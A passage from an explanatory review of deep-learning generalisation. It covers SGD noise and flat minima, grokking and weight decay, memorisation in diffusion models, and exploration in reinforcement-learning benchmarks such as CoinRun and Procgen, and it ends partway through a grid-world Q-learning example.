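| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 13 | 422 |

Both methods reached high training accuracy, so the large-batch networks had fit the data. Their test accuracy also didn't show the peak and decline that occur when a network trains for too long. Keskar and colleagues suggested that large batches lack the "explorative" properties of small ones and converge to a minimum near the starting point. Consistent with this, small-batch training ended 3 to 10 times as far from its starting point as large-batch training did.

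They also ran small-batch training for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), saved a copy of the network after each one, and continued training every copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs ended in sharp minima and did no better than networks trained only with large batches. Later copies ended in flat minima and had good test accuracy. Apparently the noise was needed only until the network had found a flat region.

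One of their results counts against the view that sharpness causes the loss of accuracy. When they randomly flipped, rotated and shifted the training images, the deep large-batch networks reached 90.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 65.88% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than small-batch networks also trained on varied images. But the sharpness of the large-batch networks was still 468 on CIFAR-10 and 271 on CIFAR-100.

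### When the search stops

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used a similar branching design to find out when SGD settles on a valley. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST with a batch size of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05. At chosen times they copied the network and trained the copy with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from all the training images and so has no sampling noise. The copy descends within the valley it is already in, so its endpoint shows which valley SGD occupied when the copy was made.

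To measure the flatness of an endpoint, they took the ten largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, one for each digit class, and calculated

F = (λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₁₀)^(−1/10).

If all ten were 4, F would be 0.25. Copies that branched off later ended in flatter valleys with lower test loss than copies that branched off early, so SGD must have left its first valley and moved on to others.

The test loss of SGD itself fell and then rose again, although test accuracy had already levelled off. This can happen because a network that grows more confident has a higher loss on the images it still misclassifies. If the probability it gives to the correct label of a misclassified image falls from 10% to 1%, the loss on that image doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but accuracy stays the same.

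Yang and colleagues compared which test images the endpoints misclassified to find out when the hopping stopped. Their similarity score is the number of images that both endpoints misclassify divided by the number that at least one does. For example, two endpoints with 150 and 160 errors, 140 of them shared, would score 140/170, or 0.82. Reordering a network's neurons doesn't affect the score, because it changes the network's weights but not its errors. The freezing time is the earliest time after which all endpoints are highly similar to one another. In most settings, it came no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly.

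They then varied the noise by using learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, and ran each combination 20 times from the same initial weights. The ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, differs by a factor of 2,500 between the extremes. Stronger noise delayed freezing, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. It also left the endpoints of repeated runs further apart and made them flatter on average.

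Test accuracy varied only weakly across the grid. MNIST leaves little room for improvement, and Keskar and colleagues also found their smallest difference there, 0.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues point instead to the best test accuracy among the 20 runs, which was higher with stronger noise. This is weak evidence for better generalisation, because a wider spread tends to raise the maximum even if the average stays the same. For a normal distribution, the best of 20 draws lies on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Using the best run would also require identifying it without looking at the test set.

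### Two valleys

To explain these results, Yang and colleagues built a model with only two weights. One, y, measures progress in training. The other, x, gives the position across the landscape, which splits into two equally deep valleys as y grows. One valley is flatter than the other. As training proceeds, the ridge between them gets higher and both valleys flatten.

The important assumption is that the noise is proportional to curvature. If f is the flatness of a valley, the noise there acts like a temperature of 2Δ/f, where Δ is the learning rate times a noise strength that falls with batch size. The sharper valley is therefore hotter. The rate at which SGD crosses a ridge of height b depends mainly on e^(−b/temperature), which here is e^(−bf/2Δ). Write f₁ for the flatness of the flatter valley, f₂ for that of the sharper one, and γ for the ratio f₁/f₂. If y stayed fixed for long enough,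 the probability of being in the flatter valley would be approximately

P = 1 / [1 + γ^(−1/2) × e^(−b(f₁ − f₂)/2Δ)].

Suppose b = 1, f₁ = 2, f₂ = 1 and Δ = 0.1. The temperatures are then 0.1 and 0.2, and SGD leaves the sharper valley about 210 times as readily as the flatter one, so P is 99.5%. Doubling the noise lowers P to about 95%. This seems to contradict the experiment, in which stronger noise led to flatter solutions.

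The explanation is that y does not stay fixed. The rising ridge and the flattening valleys make crossings ever rarer, and the distribution freezes once SGD crosses too slowly to keep up with the changing landscape. This happens roughly when the escape factor of the sharper valley, e^(−bf₂/2Δ), has fallen to c/√Δ, where c depends on the speed of training and the shape of the landscape. Because f₁ = γf₂, the exponential in the formula equals this escape factor raised to the power γ − 1. The final probability is therefore

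P = 1 / [1 + γ^(−1/2) × (c/√Δ)^(γ−1)],

which rises with the noise. If one valley is twice as flat as the other, quadrupling the noise halves the odds of ending up in the sharper one. Stronger noise makes SGD less selective at any given moment, but it also keeps the choice open until the contrast between the valleys has become more pronounced. The process resembles simulated annealing, except that the changing landscape does the cooling instead of a schedule.

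In this model both valleys are equally deep, so ending in the flatter one doesn't raise the training loss. *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions* (Yang, Tang and Tu, 2022) uses an earlier model with a trade-off between flatness and training loss. It has a single valley whose floor rises slightly away from the lowest point. In the main simulation, the curvature across the valley is 8 at the lowest point and 7 at the flattest, where the training loss is 0.004 higher. With weak noise, SGD ends at the lowest point. Above a threshold, it ends at a flatter point with higher training loss, and with far too much noise it fails to converge.

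### A sharp copy of a flat minimum

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the usual measures of flatness depend on how a network's weights are scaled. Most networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so multiplying all the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 does not change the function the network computes.

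The curvature, however, changes a great deal. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, trained to turn an input of 1 into an output of 1, has the loss ½(ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. At these minima, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is a² + b². This equals 2 for a = b = 1 and 100.01 for a = 10 and b = 0.1, though both networks make the same predictions on every input. Dinh and colleagues proved that nearly any minimum of a ReLU network can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions. Another common measure of flatness, the volume of the connected region with nearly constant loss, is infinite for every minimum, so it cannot distinguish between them.

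This rules out the claim that a sharp minimum must generalise badly. Sharpness may still predict generalisation among the minima that SGD reaches, since nothing in SGD pushes it towards extreme rescalings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling accounts for part of the increase in flatness after branching, but they argue that it affects all branches similarly and so does not explain why the later ones end up flatter.

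Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, tries to fix the definition of flatness by measuring it on a version of the landscape with such symmetries removed. A repeat of the MNIST experiment would be more convincing with a measure of this kind.

### Training without noise

If the noise itself were essential, full-batch training should generalise worse however carefully one sets it up. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a standard network, ResNet-18. They started from the settings that worked best for SGD and changed them step by step:

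| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, more steps and a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with a limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same with the penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

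The original gap of 20 percentage points had almost disappeared. The first three changes to full-batch training recovered 18 of those points just by letting it run longer and more stably, so most of the gap came from poor optimisation. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) had already reduced the disadvantage of moderately large batches by similar means.

The gradient penalty recovered most of the rest. It adds to the training loss

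(η/4) × the average over batches of |g|²,

where g is the gradient on one batch. Suppose there are two batches and one weight, with gradients of 3 and −3. They cancel in the full gradient, so full-batch descent would stop there, but the penalty counts 9 for each batch and pushes the weight towards a point where the two agree better. The term comes from earlier mathematical work, which showed that SGD with finite steps approximately follows the slope of this modified loss. Geiping and colleagues computed it on fixed blocks of images, so it added no randomness. Adding the same penalty to SGD barely changed its accuracy, as one would expect if SGD already had this bias.

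The runs in the table still used random flips and crops of the images. To remove this last source of randomness, Geiping and colleagues generated ten varied copies of the training set in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD on the same copies. In another test, they added simple random noise to the gradients in untuned full-batch training. One kind of noise lowered accuracy from 75% to 61%, and another raised it only to 79%. Randomness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy on this task.

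These results are consistent with a link between flatness and good generalisation, since the modified full-batch networks also ended in visibly flatter regions than the unmodified ones. But they weaken the common inference that a failed full-batch run suggests noise is necessary for effective optimisation. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) makes this inference about the networks it studied. The first full-batch run in the table also failed, but better settings fixed the problem. The same study acknowledges that flatness and good generalisation may both result from some third factor.

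The learning rate can also lead gradient descent to flat minima without any noise. On a parabola of curvature λ, each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is greater than 2, the distance grows with every step. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent therefore cannot settle in a valley with a curvature above 20. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) describes a family of generalisation bounds based on this kind of stability. Yang and colleagues regard their mechanism as distinct, because in their model SGD favours the flatter valley even when both valleys are stable. Both mechanisms may well operate in real training, and a higher learning rate strengthens both.

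### When SGD ends in sharper minima

The gradient penalty can also be used to calculate which minimum SGD should end in. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) does this for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another. Such a network has infinitely many best solutions, because its layers can be rescaled as in the example above, and some of these solutions are arbitrarily sharp. The full-batch gradient is zero at all of them, so it does not push the network from one to another. The penalty favours those where the batch gradients fluctuate least, and Xu and colleagues proved that these all have the same sharpness.

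Whether this is the lowest possible sharpness depends on the errors in the training labels. Sharpness, measured here as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, reflects how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. The gradient fluctuations reflect the same sensitivities, but each output counts in proportion to the noise in its labels. If the noise is equal and independent across outputs, minimising the fluctuations also minimises sharpness. If one output has much noisier labels, SGD makes that output less sensitive to the weights and the others more sensitive, which raises total sharpness. For a very deep network with two outputs whose label noise has standard deviations of 1 and 10, the paper's formula gives about three times the lowest possible sharpness. With standard deviations of 1 and 100, it gives about 25 times.

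Small nonlinear networks, recurrent networks and transformers also reached sharper solutions as the label noise became more uneven. In a linear network, the sharpening stopped when Xu and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch descent, which confirms that gradient noise was responsible. Their theory covers only small learning rates, and they think very large ones might suppress the effect.

The two-valley model assumes that noise is proportional to curvature. According to this result, that is generally true in the linear networks only if the label noise is even. This may be a reasonable assumption for MNIST, but less so for data in which some classes are much more ambiguous than others. The model also relies on the landscape flattening during training, whereas Xu and colleagues note that sharpness often increases.

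Noise can even trap SGD at a maximum of the loss. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, constructed cases with a single weight w. In one of them, each step uses one example, and half the examples multiply w by 0 while the other half multiply it by 3. The average loss is −w²/4, so its maximum is at w = 0, and full-batch descent would move away from that point. SGD reaches 0 the first time it draws an example from the first half, and then never leaves. After ten steps, the chance that it is still elsewhere is 1 in 1,024. The case is artificial, but it shows that random steps are not always a useful search.

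### Generalisation with no optimiser

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) analyses a learner that has no optimiser. It picks its weights uniformly at random from all settings, within fixed limits, that fit the training data. Nobody could run this method on a large network, but it is useful for theory because any bias towards flat or simple solutions comes from the architecture alone.

They proved that this learner generalises if a much smaller network could also explain the data. Suppose the small network has 10 units per layer and the large one has 1,000. The large network contains a copy of the small one whenever 10 units in each layer have nearly the same weights as in the small network and the other 990 output zero. The weights leading out of those 990 units always multiply zero, so about 990,000 of the million weights between two layers can take any value. The copies therefore fill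 a relatively large part of the space of possible weights. A network that is wrong on 10% of new inputs has a probability of only 0.9^1000, or about 1 in 10^46, of fitting 1,000 training examples. With enough examples, nearly all the weight settings that fit the data generalise well.

Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, their bound on the error is wdWD/n, where w and d are the width and depth of the small network, W and D are those of the large one, and n is the number of examples. For a small network with w = 10 and d = 3 and a large one with W = 100 and D = 5, this is 15,000/n, so the bound is informative only with well over 15,000 examples. The bound increases with the number of wrong labels. It gives no guarantee for entirely random labels, which no small network can fit, so it is consistent with the finding that networks can memorise them.

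Other papers found a larger role for gradient descent in generalisation. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that drawing weights at random until they fit the data generalises worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. It also proved that, in one case with wide networks, this method generalises worse than gradient descent. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested networks whose weights take only two values and found that the advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.

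These results suggest that the third factor behind both flatness and generalisation may be how much of weight space a function occupies. If functions that generalise well occupy large regions, a network that computes one of them can tolerate changes to many of its weights, so it would tend to look flat whether or not noise had led it there.

### Whether this is exploration

SGD noise makes a network try solutions that do not look best at the time, and on MNIST a longer search led to flatter solutions. In that sense the noise provides undirected exploration, as Boltzmann exploration does. SGD keeps no record of the valleys it has visited and cannot test which of them generalises. It leaves sharp valleys more often only because the noise is usually stronger there.

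Unlike a gambler's trial pulls on slot machines, SGD noise adds no new data. It cannot fill a gap in the training set, so it can improve generalisation only by changing which solution training reaches among those that fit the same examples.

Noise's contribution to generalisation seems modest. On CIFAR-10, guessing gives 10% accuracy and SGD reached 95.7%, an improvement of 85.7 points. Full-batch training achieved 65.4 of those points with unsuitable settings and practically all of them with suitable ones. In Keskar and colleagues' experiments, large batches lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 5.3 points, and at least part of that loss was avoidable. Training with noisy steps does reach good solutions in far fewer passes through the data than full-batch training. But most of a classifier's ability to generalise must have other sources, probably its architecture and regularities in the data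 that a simple function can capture.

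## Networks that memorise before they generalise, and the reverse

An image classifier usually gets better on training and test images at about the same time. On some small arithmetic tasks, a network instead memorises its training examples and only much later, with no new data, begins to get new cases right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. In most experiments, weight decay pushes the network steadily towards a solution that generalises, although the process looks like a search that continues after the network has fitted the training data perfectly. Image generators generalise first and memorise later, so training them for longer makes them worse.

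### A table with missing entries

Modular arithmetic works like a clock, on which 9 + 5 is 2. For addition modulo 97, the full table of sums has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on a random share of the entries in such tables and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5.

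In the best-known run from Power et al. (2022), a network was trained on half of the division table modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half hardly rose above chance until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to get close to perfect. The delay was typical of all the operations in the paper, including addition, when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, the two accuracies rose together.

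### How a network adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer that memorised before it generalised performs addition modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and generalised after around 10,000 epochs. They found that it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, which suits modular addition because a full turn returns to zero.

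Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. One step around the circle is w = 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The network needs only the cosine and sine of each angle, which are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5 and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. School trigonometry gives the values for the sum:

cos(5w + 4w) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin(5w + 4w) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

These belong to an angle of 102.9°, which is two steps. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(5 + 4 − c)), which it can calculate from the two values above and the cosine and sine of wc:

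| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers, steps of 1/113 of a turn would give neighbouring answers almost equal scores. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the first frequency but −0.99 on the second. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its performance clearly worse, while removing everything else improved it.

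*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the same periodic computation can be concentrated in a small circuit or spread over almost the whole network, depending on the learning rule.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked how much the network relied on these frequencies during training. The network memorised until epoch 1,400. Test loss then stayed flat until epoch 9,400, but removing the five frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training examples, so the network must have been gradually switching to the trigonometric method. The memorised solution then faded and test loss fell sharply between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, so the sudden jump in test accuracy came at the end of a gradual change.

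### Why the rule can displace the memorised answers

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates the role of weight decay with a two-weight model. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and learns addition from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit this example exactly, but only (1, 1) adds every pair of numbers correctly.

Training starts at (−1, 1). The example pushes both weights up equally, so within about ten steps they are close to (0, 2). At that point, the model would give 3 + 5 as 10. The training example has no effect on the difference between the weights, which is still 2, but weight decay shrinks it by a constant proportion per step. After a few hundred steps the weights are close to (1, 1), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Halving the weight decay doubles the time this second stage takes.

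In a large network, it is less obvious that the rule needs smaller weights than memorisation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that this depends on the amount of training data. A network lowers its training loss by becoming more confident, which usually requires larger weights, while weight decay penalises their size. Each new example adds to what a memorising circuit must store, so the circuit needs larger weights to stay equally confident. A circuit that computes the rule already gets the new example right, so it does not need larger weights. Above some critical number of examples, the rule therefore needs smaller weights than memorisation for the same confidence. Grokking occurs if the network also learns the rule more slowly than it memorises.

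Varma and colleagues tested this by forcing networks to memorise random labels. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, but networks that used the trigonometric method did not. The theory also predicted that grokking could be reversed, so the researchers trained a network on the full addition table and then continued training it on only a small part. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy collapsed to almost zero, although the second stage included no new or contradictory examples. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, since both circuits face the same penalty.

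Near the critical dataset size, neither solution should have a clear advantage. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling test accuracy. These successful predictions are good evidence that weight decay, when used, selects the rule. But the famous run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves their explanation incomplete.

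### Large initial weights and rounding errors

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to weights that are too large. They found that networks could fit the training data at any weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) above some level, but generalised well only in a narrower range. A network that starts above this range quickly finds a fit nearby and then has to wait for its weights to shrink. If weight decay of strength γ is the only force left, the norm falls from w₀ to w₀e^(−γt) after time t, so it reaches a suitable level w_c at

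t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

Reducing the weight decay γ from 1 to 0.03 makes the delay before generalisation 33 times as long. When Liu and colleagues trained one small network to imitate another, the time to generalise was indeed inversely proportional to γ, while the time to fit the training data did not change. They also produced grokking on MNIST by using only 1,000 training images and enlarging the initial weights. On an arithmetic task, they almost eliminated grokking by holding the weight norm at a small value.

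However, grokking does not require a falling norm. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that networks without weight decay often fail to grok because of rounding errors. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further by multiplying all its scores by a constant, which leaves its answers unchanged. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If the correct answer's score is 17 higher than another's, the other's exponential is only e^(−17), or about 0.00000004, times as large. In 32-bit arithmetic this is too small to change the sum, so the computed loss becomes exactly zero and the example no longer pushes the network towards the correct answer.

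Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. Networks then grokked without weight decay, even though their weights grew considerably. In a second experiment, they removed the part of each gradient that merely rescales the weights:

g − [(θ·g)/(θ·θ)]θ,

where θ is the list of all weights. With this change, training and test accuracy improved without the long delay, and one network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Much of the usual delay therefore comes from steps that make the network more confident without changing what it predicts.

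Results from 2026 fit a combination of these explanations better than any one of them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) finds that in two-layer networks weight decay acts as a threshold for the periodic structure to form. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026), a study of 960 runs, treats the delay as something the choice of architecture can shorten. In the 12,000-parameter networks of *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), memorisation came only slightly before generalisation, so a network can learn a rule without a long delay.

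### Random search or a steady push

After memorisation, the network's weights keep changing while still fitting the training data. One hypothesis is that they follow a random walk until they reach a solution that generalises. A random walk needs about L² steps to get as far as L steps in a straight line. *How to explain grokking* (2024) uses this to explain why memorisation can take 10³ steps and generalisation 10⁶. These are roughly the figures from the division run, which had random batches and no weight decay, so the hypothesis is most plausible there.

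The random-walk explanation does not fit the run that Nanda and colleagues analysed. That network memorised in 1,400 epochs, so a random walk would have taken about 1,400 squared, or two million, epochs to generalise, but the network had finished generalising by epoch 14,000. Every step used the full training set, so there was no sampling noise to drive a random walk. The slow growth of the trigonometric circuit also looks like steady progress.

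Musat proves that weight decay keeps changing a network after it has memorised the training data, in an idealised case with smooth networks, very small steps and very weak weight decay. Near a perfect fit, gradient descent on the training loss moves the network straight back towards the set of perfect fits, but not along it. Weight decay moves the network along the set, in whichever direction reduces the weight norm fastest. In small networks trained on modular addition, the actual steps matched this direction most closely during grokking.

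Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the shape of the path directly in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*. They trained one-layer transformers on (x² + y) modulo 67 with full batches and added a tiny amount of noise to see whether it would send the network in new directions. If the squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to (path length)^a, their measure is 2/a, which is 1 for a straight line and 2 for a random walk. After memorisation, the measure dropped to about 1 and the network's movement became very slow. Copies branched off at this stage and exposed to different noise also stayed close together. There was no sign of a random search, although the measure covers only 20 epochs at a time and could miss slower wandering.

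The same study also contains the best evidence that exploration can help. Whenever the path became too straight, Chan and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs of weights within a layer, which affected roughly 2% of the weights. They undid a swap only if the training loss exceeded its value at the start of training. Networks with these swaps and no weight decay generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with 3,000 for networks with weight decay. Adding large random noise to the weights gave a similar speed-up.

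Like SGD noise, these random changes add no new data. Earlier work on grokking by some of the same researchers found that solutions that generalise occupy much more of weight space than those that don't, so the changes may work because a network moving at random would tend to end up in one that does. Or they may work by keeping the training loss from becoming so small that learning almost stops. Chan and colleagues studied only one task and tuned each method for speed, so it is too early to say how general the benefit is. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes grokking mainly to noise.

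With weight decay, ordinary grokking is mostly exploitation. The network follows the slope of an objective that penalises large weights, and the memorised solution was never the best one under that objective. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking even in linear regression, and suggests that it may occur in any model where both error and complexity guide the search.

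### Image generators that generalise first

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. It learns by restoring training images to which noise has been added. A model with the lowest possible training loss would have memorised those images and would generate only copies of them.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained models with about 0.5 billion parameters on sets of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. At regular intervals during training, they generated 32,768 images and counted how many were near-copies of training images. At first, the loss fell on both the training and validation sets, and the models produced new images. Then the validation loss began to rise and copies appeared. By the end of training, the share of copies ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100% for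 the smaller ones.

In another experiment, two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 celebrity photographs, with no images in common. Early in training, they generated almost identical faces from the same starting noise, so they must have learned something about faces in general. Later in training, their outputs diverged, and each model's faces came to resemble its own training set.

Memorisation began after a training time proportional to the number of training images. Favero and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of learning. The general features of the data appear in many images, so the time needed to learn them does not depend on the size of the training set. The details of one image affect a small share of the training loss, and this share halves when the number of images doubles, so learning them takes twice as long. The same proportionality held for models that generate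 text.

This makes early stopping an effective remedy. The usual method is to monitor the validation loss and keep the weights from the point where it was lowest. For the model with 16,384 images, stopping when memorisation began gave no copies and the best image quality of the whole run, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of 5.4. (This standard measure compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.)

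On the division task of Power and colleagues, the same method would have failed badly. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell again, so anyone who stopped at the first minimum would have missed the rule. The effect of longer training depends on which solution the network learns first and which one the training objective ultimately favours:

| Task | State early on | Favoured by the objective | Effect of longer training |
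|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition with enough data and weight decay | Memorised examples | The rule | Better generalisation |
| The same task, continued on a very small subset | The rule | Memorised examples | Worse generalisation |
| Diffusion models on small image sets | General features | Copies | Worse generalisation |

The type of network does not determine whether memorisation or generalisation comes first. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a diffusion model that groks addition from images of numbers, using the same trigonometric identities as the transformer. Early stopping also does not guarantee full generalisation, because a model can start memorising before it has learned all the rules. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on sentences from an artificial grammar and found that, with moderately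 sized training sets, it started memorising after learning only the simplest rules.

### When exceptions are part of the task

Memorisation, described so far as a temporary stage or a fault, is necessary for some tasks. Learning English, for example, requires both the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and the exception that turns "go" into "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study the simplest mathematical version of such a task in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*.

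Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and each label is +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows a rule, the sign of w*·x, where w* is a fixed list of weights that the learner does not know. With probability ε, the label is a "fact", chosen by a coin flip, and the learner isn't told which labels are facts. After training, the learner's generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which it gets the rule wrong, and its memorisation error is the share of facts in the training set that it fails to reproduce.

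If the fraction of facts, ε, is 0.2, a set of 1,000 examples contains about 200 facts, of which about 100 contradict the rule by chance. The learner cannot distinguish these data from a rule with 10% of the labels flipped by mistake, but here success also includes recalling the facts. A learner that applied the true rule to everything would have a generalisation error of zero but would get half the facts wrong. One that stored every example and guessed on new inputs would get every fact right but do no better than chance on those inputs.

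Farné and colleagues calculated the errors on the rule and on the facts for kernel methods, which predict a label from an input's similarity to the training examples. Without regularisation, all the nonlinear kernels they considered could reproduce every fact. Some regularisation often improved performance on the rule but caused the model to forget facts. In kernel ridge regression, which penalises squared errors and large weights, only a special class of kernels achieved the best possible generalisation and perfect recall at once. Extra parameters help because they let the model store the exceptions. In experiments based on CIFAR-10, fixed kernels still showed a conflict between generalisation and recall, but deeper networks that learned their own representation of the images greatly reduced it.

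Whether fitting an exception counts as overfitting depends on what the network will be used for. Random disturbances and weight decay can both help a network replace memorised sums with a rule for addition, because the rule gives the answer to every sum. An arbitrary fact doesn't follow from any rule, so a network can reliably get it right only if it memorised it during training.

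## Game-playing agents that explore their training levels

Unlike image classifiers and arithmetic networks, which learn from examples collected by somebody else, a game-playing agent collects its own training data, so exploration can add information that the data would otherwise lack. Exploration clearly improves performance on new levels in small test problems. Results in larger games are mixed, and much of the improvement seems to come from better play on the training levels.

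### Training levels and test levels

Researchers used to train and test game-playing agents mostly on the same levels, so they could not tell skill from memorisation. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a game called CoinRun to separate the two. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply is practically unlimited. The agent trains on a fixed set of levels and then plays new ones from the same generator without further learning.

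Cobbe and colleagues trained a small network with three convolutional layers and a deeper one, each for 256 million time steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved:

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
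| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The small network overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels, and noticeably even with 16,000. The deeper network needed far fewer levels to avoid overfitting, but the number also depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, the deeper network with an added memory solved 92% of its 1,000 training mazes but only 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

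In one experiment, agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels either had some of their actions replaced with random ones, as in the epsilon-greedy rule, or received a larger bonus for high entropy. Each change improved generalisation more than weight decay or any other standard regulariser tested. This was early evidence of a link between exploration and generalisation, but the cause is unclear because random actions both take the agent into unfamiliar situations and stop it from relying on a memorised sequence of moves.

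Procgen, a later collection of 16 games with generated levels, became a standard benchmark. Agents usually train on 200 levels of each game. An agent that plays at random has no generalisation gap, so a small gap doesn't show that an agent plays well. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore measured how well random play does. In the game heist, random play scored 3.15 on new levels, while agents trained for 8 million steps scored 2.88. Training for 25 million steps raised the score on the training levels to 6.94 but made no difference on new ones.

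The score also depends on how a trained agent picks its actions. In the game Miner, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled actions from their policy, but 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which is less than the 1.17 scored by random play.

### The 5×5 grid

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) uses a five-by-five grid to isolate the effect of exploration. During training, the agent always starts in the top-left corner and the goal is in the top-right corner. In the test, the agent starts in the bottom-left corner, with the goal unchanged. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of −0.04, and an episode lasts at most 250 moves. The best possible total is 1.88 in training, with four moves, and 1.72 in the test, with eight.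 An agent that never reaches the goal gets −10.

The agent learns by Q-learning. It keeps a table with an entry for each of the four moves on each square, which estimates the future reward after that move. Each time it makes a move, it shifts the entry slightly towards

reward + 0.9 × the highest entry for the next square.

The correct entry for the best move is 2 on a square beside the goal, 1.76 one square further away, and 0.75 in the bottom-left corner. Each entry depends on the entries for the next square, so knowledge of the goal spreads backwards one square at a time, along the routes the agent takes.

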